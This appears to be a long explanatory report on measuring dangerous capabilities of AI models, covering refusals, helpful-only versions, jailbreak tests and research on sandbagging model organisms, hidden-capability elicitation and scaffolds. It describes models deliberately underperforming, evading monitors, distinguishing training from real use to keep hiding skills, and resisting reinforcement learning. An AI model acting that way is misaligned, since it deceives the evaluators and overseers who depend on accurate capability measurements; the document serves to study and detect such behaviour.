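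Suppose a model refuses 80 of the 200 tasks in a test, attempts the other 120 and solves 60. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the score is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. The success rate among attempted tasks is 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. Without refusals, the model might have solved none of the 80 refused tasks or all of them, so its score could be anywhere from 30% to 140 ÷ 200, or 70%.

The 50% figure is right only if the refused tasks are about as hard for the model as the rest. That assumption is risky because models don't refuse at random. The tasks that look most dangerous may be the hardest, or they may be easy tasks that contain alarming words.

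A score corrected for refusals becomes less reliable as the model refuses more questions. SecureBio had this problem in April 2026 when it compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with older models on questions about high-concern human pathogens. Anthropic's Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. If a model refuses exactly 90% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 7% to 97%.

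Now suppose the developer supplies a helpful-only version, which refuses only 4 of the 200 tasks and solves 110. If it refused none, it would score between 55% and 57%. The range has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 2, and sampling error is now the larger source of uncertainty, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the danger threshold were 50%, the original headline score would put the model well below it, while the helpful-only score would put it slightly above.

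OpenAI uses 60 multiple-choice questions to measure the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat, and compares the results with an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-5.4 scored 65%, which is below the baseline. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score was 83.8%, which is above it.

OpenAI now reports both figures for this test. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, says the reason is to avoid underestimates. Counting every refusal as a success is a cautious rule for a release decision, and it needs no special version of the model. But the resulting score doesn't show whether the model is able to answer, since a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%.

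### Caution that a refusal count misses

Developers increasingly train models to do something between refusing and trying their best, a possibility the example has so far left out. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI researchers wanted to move away from training models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. Many questions in biology and cybersecurity can be answered safely at a high level, even though a detailed answer could help an attacker.

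Giving a general answer instead of refusing may well be better for users, but it makes a test harder to interpret. If the question requires detail, the general answer gets a low mark, and a program that searches for refusals won't flag it. OpenAI's adjusted scores count these "safe completions" as correct along with refusals, but someone first has to recognise that the model held something back.

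Three SecureBio experts spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off. The models often moved the conversation to general concepts and left out the practical details. In one case GPT-5.4, which the experts used for comparison, said it was avoiding an answer that would "meaningfully increase operational capability". GPT-5.5 only suggested other sources, so a reader couldn't tell from its answer alone whether it had withheld the details or didn't know them.

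So even the 70% in the example may be too low. Suppose 15 of the 60 failed attempts were cautious answers from a model that could have done better. The score could then have been as high as 155 ÷ 200, or 77.5%.

Refusal counts can also be too high. In one SecureBio task, the model must design DNA fragments that get past the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of attempts, but it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. In a protein-design planning task, every run contained a refusal, but in many the model then researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio excluded all such runs from its refusal-corrected scores, including those that had earned marks.

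With a helpful-only model, evaluators have much less need to work out whether a failed attempt reflects a refusal or a lack of capability, provided the developer's training removed vague answers as well as explicit refusals. Experts can check for vague answers by reading a sample of the failed attempts to see whether the answers are wrong or only lack detail.

### Is the helpful-only version as capable as the released one?

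Testing a version without refusals may still underestimate the released model's capabilities. That version may have missed the last rounds of training that improved the released model, or the extra training that removed its refusals may have damaged other skills.

The few published comparisons don't suggest that removing refusals greatly reduces a model's capabilities. SecureBio tested a representative launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree version of the same checkpoint. In one test, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper describing it. The launch candidate recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, and the railfree version recovered 85%, according to OpenAI's card. This small difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the railfree version was worse.

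The launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task outright. The railfree version set a new record, and in the large majority of attempts it found a method that evaded a commercial screening program. The method was already known and would be inconvenient to use in practice, so this isn't evidence of a new route to a weapon. But a score of zero based on the launch candidate's refusals would have greatly understated the model's ability. An evaluator who had only that version, even with its filters off, would have learned nothing about what the model could do on this task.

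For four knowledge tests, OpenAI's card gives only the best score from either version without identifying which version achieved it, so readers can't use those results to check whether the two are equally skilled. Bowen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from Meta's openly available Llama 3 models. Fine-tuning these models to be helpful-only made them refuse much less, and they remained about as accurate on multiple-choice chemistry questions.

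Evaluators can do the same kind of check themselves by comparing the two versions on tasks that both attempt. In the 200-task example, the helpful-only version should solve roughly 60 of the 120 tasks that the released model attempted. If it solved only 40, it would be a weaker model, and its overall score would probably be too low. If it solved 80, either it had received extra training or the released model had been holding back on some tasks it appeared to attempt.

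### When prompting a helpful-only model is enough

A model that never refuses can still perform below its full ability. Redwood Research's analysis sets out the conditions under which a test score can serve as an upper bound on the model's performance in use. The testers must be at least as skilled and well resourced as the attackers they stand in for. The harder condition is that the model must not perform better in real use than it did in the test.

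Redwood argues that to justify relying on prompts alone, a developer should first list the ways the model might underperform. It might sandbag, retain some aversion to harmful tasks even after helpful-only training, or imitate how a person would do the task when it could do better by its own methods.

The developer then has to show that helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. Training can only correct a behaviour that appears during training. Aversion to harm should affect many kinds of dangerous task, so training on some of those tasks would probably expose it and remove it. Sandbagging could be much more selective. If a model underperformed only on the few most important tests, it would behave normally throughout helpful-only training, so the training would not correct the sandbagging.

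So the argument also needs evidence that selective sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood suggests checking whether the model can work out a sandbagging strategy, whether its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while solving harder ones. Redwood thought that models at the time of writing couldn't sandbag so selectively, and that prompting a helpful-only version would therefore be enough.

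It has become harder to assume that a model is doing its best in an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. The testers told it to do this, so the result doesn't show that Astra would do it unprompted. The evidence on whether models choose to underperform is more reassuring. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, Apollo Research gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and its accuracy did not drop. But Sol is an earlier model, and the test covered only one form of sandbagging.

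If the developer can't rule out sandbagging, Redwood's next step is capability-specific fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on examples of the dangerous task itself, then measures it on separate test tasks. Three things must hold for this to work:

- A model that would sandbag on the test tasks also does so on the training tasks.
- The training penalises poor performance.
- The penalty actually removes the sandbagging.

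Training a model not to sandbag (deliberately underperform) can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is collusion, in which the model secretly cooperates with another AI system. If the model sandbags only on collusion, the training does not address the sandbagging. But if the developer adds collusion to the training tasks, the model may learn the skill from the examples, and the test would no longer show what it could do before training.

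Training can also reward a model for matching a lower standard than its own if the people who write the examples are less skilled than the model. Reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding the model's own successful attempts, but it can't reward the model's best strategy if the model never tries it. Redwood suggests human overseers could tell the model which strategies to try and check that it followed instructions. Researchers have also tested fine-tuning on models with deliberately hidden capabilities.

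For knowledge questions and other tasks where sandbagging seems unlikely, a helpful-only model and good prompts may be enough. Where a model could plausibly recognise the test and has some reason to fail it, evaluators also need to fine-tune the model. If a developer supplies a helpful-only version but no way to train it, sandbagging, the most worrying cause of underperformance, remains a problem even though refusals, the most common cause, have been removed.

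### The case for reporting results before and after mitigations

A helpful-only test also gives no information about whether a product's safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues accept this, and they argue that companies should publish two sets of results. "Pre-mitigation" tests measure what the model can do with no refusals, and "post-mitigation" tests measure how much of that a user can get from the restricted version. They set out what the combinations would mean for release:

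| | The restricted model reliably refuses | The restricted model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe behind an API with restrictions; the company must protect the weights and withhold white-box access | Not safe to release in any form until safeguards improve |

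To show how refusals affect capability estimates, one paper tested four models from 2024. It had no access to versions from before safety mitigations were added, so it estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the public models almost never refused. It then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter judged unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

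OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar capability scores, between 70% and 75%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three complied with 10–15%. If 60% were the highest acceptable capability score, o1 might be safe to offer through an API, but GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first. Evaluators would need both measurements to distinguish o1 from all the other models, because its capability score was close to GPT-4o's and its compliance rate was close to those of the two less capable models.

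The numbers are rough. With 39 requests, 10–15% is only four to six answers, and Bowen and colleagues chose the 60% limit for illustration. Multiple-choice questions also measure knowledge, not the ability to carry out a plan. The method was a workaround for missing access, and it wouldn't work for long agent tasks, where the task itself often triggers refusals.

At the time of the survey, OpenAI's system card for o1 was the best example of reporting both low-refusal and post-mitigation tests. Google reported only post-mitigation tests for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic reported only low-refusal tests. Outside evaluators mostly tested restricted models, possibly because they couldn't get access to any others.

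A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do anything dangerous or because its safeguards hold. Either argument would be enough if it were certain, but neither ever is, so it helps to have both. Both results also help with planning, according to Bowen and colleagues. Weak refusals in a harmless model are an early warning about its successor, and a capability score shows how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed.

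When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without being redesigned. On CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Sol succeeded 83.6% of the time without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best jailbreak and no blocking, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. When OpenAI first tried the attack against its safeguards, the success rate was 10.0%, and after further fixes it was zero. That zero applies only to this attack, and someone who finds another that gets past the safeguards and preserves as much capability could reach a success rate near 83%.

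Testing a helpful-only model cannot replace testing safeguards. In SecureBio's test after the limited release, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. Evaluators could not have found this gap by testing the helpful-only version of Sol, because that version does not refuse.

### What a leak would add

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that making a helpful-only version just for testing creates a security risk, because the company then has another dangerous set of weights to protect, possibly outside its normal training process. They think strict security and restricted access can deal with this risk.

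The added danger depends on whether an attacker steals the model's weights or a login. Someone who steals the ordinary model's weights can already remove its refusals easily, so stealing the helpful-only weights would save a capable attacker only a little work. Stealing an evaluator's login to the helpful-only version makes a bigger difference, because the attacker might avoid both the refusals and the filters they would face in the public product. They also wouldn't need the skill to run or retrain a large model.

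Developers can limit this risk and still share the model. METR tested the railfree version of Sol through an API, without holding the weights. OpenAI could have logged every request and closed the account when the work ended. These controls make a leaked login easier to notice and quicker to shut off, but they wouldn't prevent accidents during the tests, which can be more serious when a model no longer declines harmful instructions.

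## Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities

Nobody knows the full capabilities of a new model, so evaluators can't check how much their tests missed. Researchers get around this by hiding a capability themselves. They train a model that does well on some task to do badly, then see which kinds of access restore its original performance. They call the altered model a "model organism".

If the original model scored 75% and the altered one scores 25%, a technique that raises the score to 65% has recovered 40 of the 50 missing points, or 80%. An evaluator of a real model would see only the 25% and the 65%, and couldn't tell whether the model's highest possible score was 65% or 95%.

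### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced the usual way to hide a capability deliberately, which is to train a model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Supplying the password proves that the model still has the capability. Researchers then test whether elicitation techniques can recover it without the password.

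The main tasks were 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code to criticise, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. For programming, a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters imitated Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size. The researchers used separate problems for locking the models, elicitation and the final score.

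On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. A model trained on one category of mathematics problem also recovered its performance on the others, and training often carried over between subjects even when each had its own password. But examples from a subject the researchers hadn't locked did little to unlock the rest.

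### Why one good answer can be enough

A single solved programming problem contains almost no information about how to solve thousands of different ones. If training on it raises a model's score on all of them, the model must already have had the skill, and the training only changed when the model uses it. A password-locked model in effect has two ways of answering and a rule for choosing between them. Changing that rule probably takes a much smaller adjustment to the weights than learning to program, so a little training can be enough.

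This also helps explain why MMLU needed more examples. A weak model guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the strong way of answering is right 75% of the time, it produces a correct letter only three times as often as guessing does, so one correct letter barely distinguishes the two. A weak model would almost never write a correct 30-line program, so one such program distinguishes them clearly. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a model can memorise a letter more easily than a whole answer.

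Part of the recovery may have little to do with the content of the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Almost any further training may weaken a lock created by earlier training.

### Circuit-broken models

Researchers have also built stronger locks by circuit-breaking models. They first add a password lock, then train the model so that its activations change drastically whenever the password is missing. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), which uses 48 altered models, does this second step by training each of several middle layers to push the activations away from those the model had before. The password lock changes which answer the model gives, while circuit-breaking also disrupts the computation that would lead to a good one.

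In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on both kinds of model. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On the harder test, code generation by circuit-broken models, only fine-tuning worked, including anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to answer harmful requests directly. An evaluator with black-box access would therefore have found the multiple-choice ability but missed the coding ability, with no sign of which result was wrong.

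But fine-tuning doesn't always beat prompting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods on four altered Mistral models. The figures below are accuracy in percent. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of Mistral before and after instruction training. Prefilling means the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's answer.

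| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| The paper's own weight edits | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

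On the password-locked models, two methods that need only black-box access did better than fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that fine-tuning on one good answer was often enough. The training recipe may explain some of the discrepancy. Greenblatt and colleagues found that many passes through the same few examples worked best, and in the Mistral experiments fine-tuning results varied widely between trials, by 12 to 17 points either way on the password-locked base model. A single failed fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent. Evaluators need time for several runs, and they should try the black-box methods too.

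### Editing activations

The assessment of steering has also changed. Steering usually adds a fixed amount of some pattern to a model's activations. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) instead measured how strongly the pattern is present when a model answers honestly, and set the pattern to that strength.

On one small Qwen model, the pattern's strength was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved the strength from the locked value to the unlocked value, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, or roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the strength to zero covers only 29% of the distance and recovered 26% of the accuracy gap. The capability therefore seems to return once the pattern's strength passes a threshold, and earlier attempts at steering probably didn't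 change the strength enough to reach it.

Across 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the technique recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. On the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two Mistral models but only 44% for a Gemma model. It failed on circuit-broken models because later layers disrupted the activations again after each edit. It could unlock programming ability in models built for code but worked poorly on a general reasoning model.

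The technique needs only two to five pairs of examples, but the model must do its best in one example of each pair and underperform in the other. Le and colleagues could produce these pairs because they knew the password. An evaluator who doesn't know it would have to find a context in which the model already does its best. That context can be harmless, since a pattern that the researchers measured on school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But the pattern differed depending on whether a model hid its ability because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so an evaluator can't reuse a pattern from one kind of sandbagging on another.

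Editing activations matches fine-tuning here but requires white-box access, while fine-tuning requires only grey-box access. White-box access mainly helps by showing where in the network the lock is, which fine-tuning doesn't do.

### Undoing unlearning

Password locks are made for experiments, but developers do try to remove dangerous knowledge from models they release, a process called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning had actually removed the knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one published model, for 65 in all. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that altered only the input and six "tampering" attacks that altered the model's activations or weights.

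The original model answered 70% of questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology that could be misused. After the most successful unlearning method, representation rerouting (the technique behind circuit-breaking), it scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised the score to 28%, so an evaluator who could only prompt the model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack, however, raised it to 66%.

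Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The AI Security Institute then supplied a private input attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

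Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve, even for models that users can't fine-tune. This seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but the estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because an input attack did better on one model in the first comparison and on five in the second. Tampering results also modestly improved predictions of the worst input attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

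Fine-tuning on biology texts may have taught the model the material again. This is implausible for a single training step, but longer runs are harder to interpret. A password lock avoids the problem because the password shows what the model could already do, whereas with unlearning, the original score shows only what the model knew before the unlearning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal way to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an existing capability from fine-tuning that adds one. The difference matters less to an evaluator if an attacker could do the same training just as easily.

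### Finding the sandbagger

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding capabilities. Evaluators of a real model don't know whether it is hiding any, and they can also wrongly accuse an honest one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. The blue team didn't know how many models underperformed, or which ones. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

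| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made a 70-billion-parameter Llama imitate an 8-billion one on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made the same Llama underperform only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing hidden; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing hidden; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
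| Yew | Nothing hidden; a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%. It judged one of the five models correctly without training access and two with it. Its first report named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, since it was most suspicious of the reasoning tasks, where Oak wasn't sandbagging. The scoring rule may have pushed the team towards extreme numbers, so the percentages are better treated as verdicts than as careful estimates.

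**Black-box methods** did worst. The red team had trained Cedar to match the smaller model's probabilities for each token, so its mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a weak model. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses, but some honest models improved as much as Cedar did. An automated transcript reader also found suspicious patterns in honest models. In an easier trial game, where the red team had trained two sandbaggers on outputs from a model told to underperform, reading transcripts exposed one of them and caused no false alarms.

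**Probes** did better. The blue team's deception probes gave Cedar high scores across many tasks. But double negatives also triggered them, which cast suspicion on Baobab, and they failed altogether on Oak. The blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the Cedar result. After the game, the researchers tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging, which would have been about as useful as the deception probes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later reported that an activation-based method clearly flagged a Gemma-2 model that sandbagged on multiple-choice questions. That model's accuracy dropped to near random, though, while Cedar imitated a plausible weaker model.

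Training on one correct answer to a test question was the most successful method. It restored Cedar's performance on every task, and Cedar's scores improved more on tasks where it had hidden more of its ability. The blue team ran out of time before it could train on the hacking challenges, so it didn't detect Oak's hidden capabilities. The same training, run after the game, raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points.

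Training a model on one task did not always uncover a skill it was hiding on another. After training on one worked science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on hacking and 41 on noughts and crosses, because it had been sandbagging on all three. Oak hid only its hacking skill, so training it on reasoning or programming didn't improve its hacking at all. If a developer lets evaluators fine-tune on approved general data and not on the dangerous task itself, the evaluators may rule out broad sandbagging but miss a model that hides only the dangerous skill.

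Anti-refusal training recovered none of the hidden capabilities of either sandbagging model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks went down. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies where this method succeeded often used training data much more similar to the test data.

Training also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on a hard science test, so the blue team kept accusing it of hiding capabilities. Most models learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly from one example, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves. Oak gained 35 points from training, although its trigger unlocked only 13. The size of an improvement is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

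Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task before measuring dangerous capabilities, without first trying to establish whether the models are sandbagging. Evaluators don't need to know why a model was underperforming to find out what it can do. Detecting sandbagging still matters, because a model that deliberately deceives its testers is a problem even if the capability it hides is harmless.

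### When training does not restore the capability

Evaluators struggle to supply good answers when none of them can do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models then outperformed Llama-7B but often remained well below their real ability, no matter how many examples they were trained on. The researchers thought this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company had fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

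Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers, as long as someone can score the model's attempts and the model sometimes succeeds. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average score is 0.125 and the successful attempt is above it. If all eight fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the scores. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a success in a group of eight less than 1% of the time.

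Greenblatt and colleagues saw this happen by accident. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but it did much worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated hardly ever found a right answer.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, to underperform in ways that would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. On WMDP-Bio, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a version that aimed for wrong answers from 25% to over 50%. A version that picked the shortest answer did not improve, even though it followed its rule only about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first version. Picking wrong answers at random produces varied responses that the training can reinforce, while always picking the shortest answer does not.

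In another version, the trigger was a line of code that loads the AI Security Institute's testing software. The model passed about 65% of programming tests without that line and about 20% with it. A strongly trained version stayed at about 20% throughout reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on good answers from a smaller Qwen model fully restored its performance within about 100 steps. On biology questions with a search tool, ten steps were enough. So an evaluator could get a falsely low score through an interface that only accepts rewards, and avoid it with one that accepts worked answers.

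Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, looked at evaluators who are less capable than the model. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in mathematics, science and programming, and then tried to undo this with weaker models as supervisors. The figures come from The Decoder's news report on the study:

- Fine-tuning on ten verified answers recovered 83–99% of full performance.
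- Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini recovered 85–94%. With Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor, this fell to 40% in mathematics.
- Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. The model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor accepted.
- Fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning recovered 88–99%, even with the weaker supervisor.

In the combined method, fine-tuning gets the model to give some right answers instead of consistently wrong ones, which reinforcement learning can then reward. This is encouraging for tests of skills that few experts have, where evaluators may be able to get only ten checked answers.

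The method depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the researchers gave it cues that distinguished the two, recovery with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The model could answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and then underperform again afterwards. Evaluators who fine-tune through a developer's interface would need to know how the prompts and settings in training differ from those in real use.

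### The techniques compared

| Technique | Access needed | What it recovered or found | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, worked examples and prefilling | Black-box, if the interface allows prefilling | 50–58% accuracy on password-locked Mistral models | Cedar; coding by circuit-broken models |
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | One of two sandbaggers in the trial game of Taylor and colleagues | Cedar; many false alarms |
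| Fine-tuning on correct answers to the test task | Grey-box | Cedar and Oak in full, from one answer; 83–99% in the work of Ryd and colleagues, from ten | Password-locked Mistral models; models that can recognise training |
| Fine-tuning on other tasks | Grey-box | Cedar | Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Grey-box | Hidden ability in *The Elicitation Game* | Cedar and Oak |
| Reinforcement learning | Grey-box, if the interface accepts rewards | Most of the hidden programming ability in the work of Greenblatt and colleagues | Models that never try a good answer |
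| Noise in the weights | White-box | Some temporary improvement in the work of Jang and colleagues | Mistral models; little difference between sandbagging and honest performance in Taylor and colleagues' models |
| Probes | White-box | Signs of deception in Cedar | Oak; false alarms from double negatives |
| Editing activations | White-box | 94–101% of the gap on 11 password-locked models | Circuit-broken models |

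Fine-tuning on the test task has the best record of recovering hidden capabilities, and it needs only grey-box access. The results give less support to full white-box access for this purpose. The choice of method may also depend on who is evaluating, since a team of biologists could probably write ten good answers more easily than it could validate a probe.

### Do the results carry over to real models?

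The locks may be unusually easy to undo. Researchers mostly add them with a short period of training at the end, which can leave a shallow change. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to be locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. The hidden skill might also have been easier to recover in their larger models than in a real case, because the researchers had trained those models to be good at the task.

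*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* found that its training methods restored the performance of models that a system prompt had told to sandbag. The methods did this by making the models worse at following system prompts in general, rather than by teaching them anything about sandbagging. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on models trained to sandbag, but had trouble making any that kept sandbagging when even weak methods were applied.

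In some ways, real sandbagging could be easier to catch. Taylor and Bloom, two members of the team, note in their commentary *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]* that the red team trained its models directly to underperform, so Cedar never had to work out when to do so. A real model might have to work that out in its reasoning trace, where a monitor could read it. Jang and colleagues' models did reason about underperforming, and monitors distinguished them from weaker but honest models. However, a model that understood what it was doing might adapt to attempts to elicit the hidden capability, which no password-locked model does.

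Taylor and Bloom also concede that their sandbaggers weren't very different from ordinary models that need a better prompt. In both cases, some change to the input raises the score. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence about under-elicitation in general, but weaker evidence about deliberate deception.

Refusals seem easier to remove than these locks. Anti-refusal training quickly removed Cedar's and Oak's refusals but left their sandbagging in place. A helpful-only model may therefore still sandbag, a possibility Redwood's analysis left open.

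The models are also small and few. All 65 of Che and colleagues' models come from one 8-billion-parameter Llama, and both sandbagging models in the auditing game come from one 70-billion-parameter Llama. Even gpt-oss-120b, an openly released model, is well behind the best closed ones. Ten models and one blue team aren't enough to estimate how often any method would succeed, and the blue team may have failed as much because of its deadline as because of its tools.

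Most of the tests had short answers that a program could check. A dangerous capability may involve weeks of laboratory planning or a long attack on a network, and nobody can write the ideal transcript for such a task in advance. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's answers could disrupt its way of reasoning and lower its score. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't show how much more a model could do with better tools or a better scaffold.

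## How scaffolds, budgets and grading change the measured result

Researchers measure the effect of a scaffold by giving one model the same tasks several times and changing only the software around it. The score hardly changes in some of these comparisons and nearly doubles in others. The amount of computing an evaluator pays for and the rules for deciding whether an attempt succeeded can also change the result.

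### The parts of a scaffold

Many sources call the scaffold a harness. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a small practice network and read a file on one of its machines.

The control loop sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model writes its next action, such as a command that lists the machines on the network. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the record back. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, tokens, time or money.

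The tools determine what the model can do at each step. They might include a command line, a file editor and a web browser. A model that needs a network scanner but doesn't have one may spend much of its attempt writing one.

The model carries over from earlier steps only what the scaffold sends back to it. Besides the record of earlier steps, a scaffold may let the model keep notes or a to-do list in a file. If a command times out or the model mistypes a tool request, one scaffold might end the attempt, while another might return the error message and let the model try again.

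When the record of a task gets too long, a scaffold can use compaction, which means having the model summarise its earlier work and replacing the full record with the summary. This is needed because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, it is full after 100 steps. Replacing 180,000 tokens with a 5,000-token summary makes room for another 87 steps. Dropping the oldest steps would also make room, but it might lose a password that the model found in step 3. With compaction, the model can carry on as long as the summary includes the password.

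OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, when the scaffold used compaction. It does not quantify the gain, but it concludes that testing without compaction would under-elicit some models.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes four popular scaffolds that combine these parts in different ways. ReAct is little more than the basic control loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the best-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor and much longer instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code also has long instructions, and it can start extra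 copies of the model to search files or plan.

### One model in several scaffolds

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. In November 2025 the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models on the same tests, reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which gives scores for four of Anthropic's models:

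| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Claude Code, the better scaffold for Opus 4.5, was also cheaper. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists $87 for the whole test, compared with at least $153 for the runs that scored 42%. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, but only by four tasks out of 45, with one run in each scaffold, so the difference could be chance.

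The team wasn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

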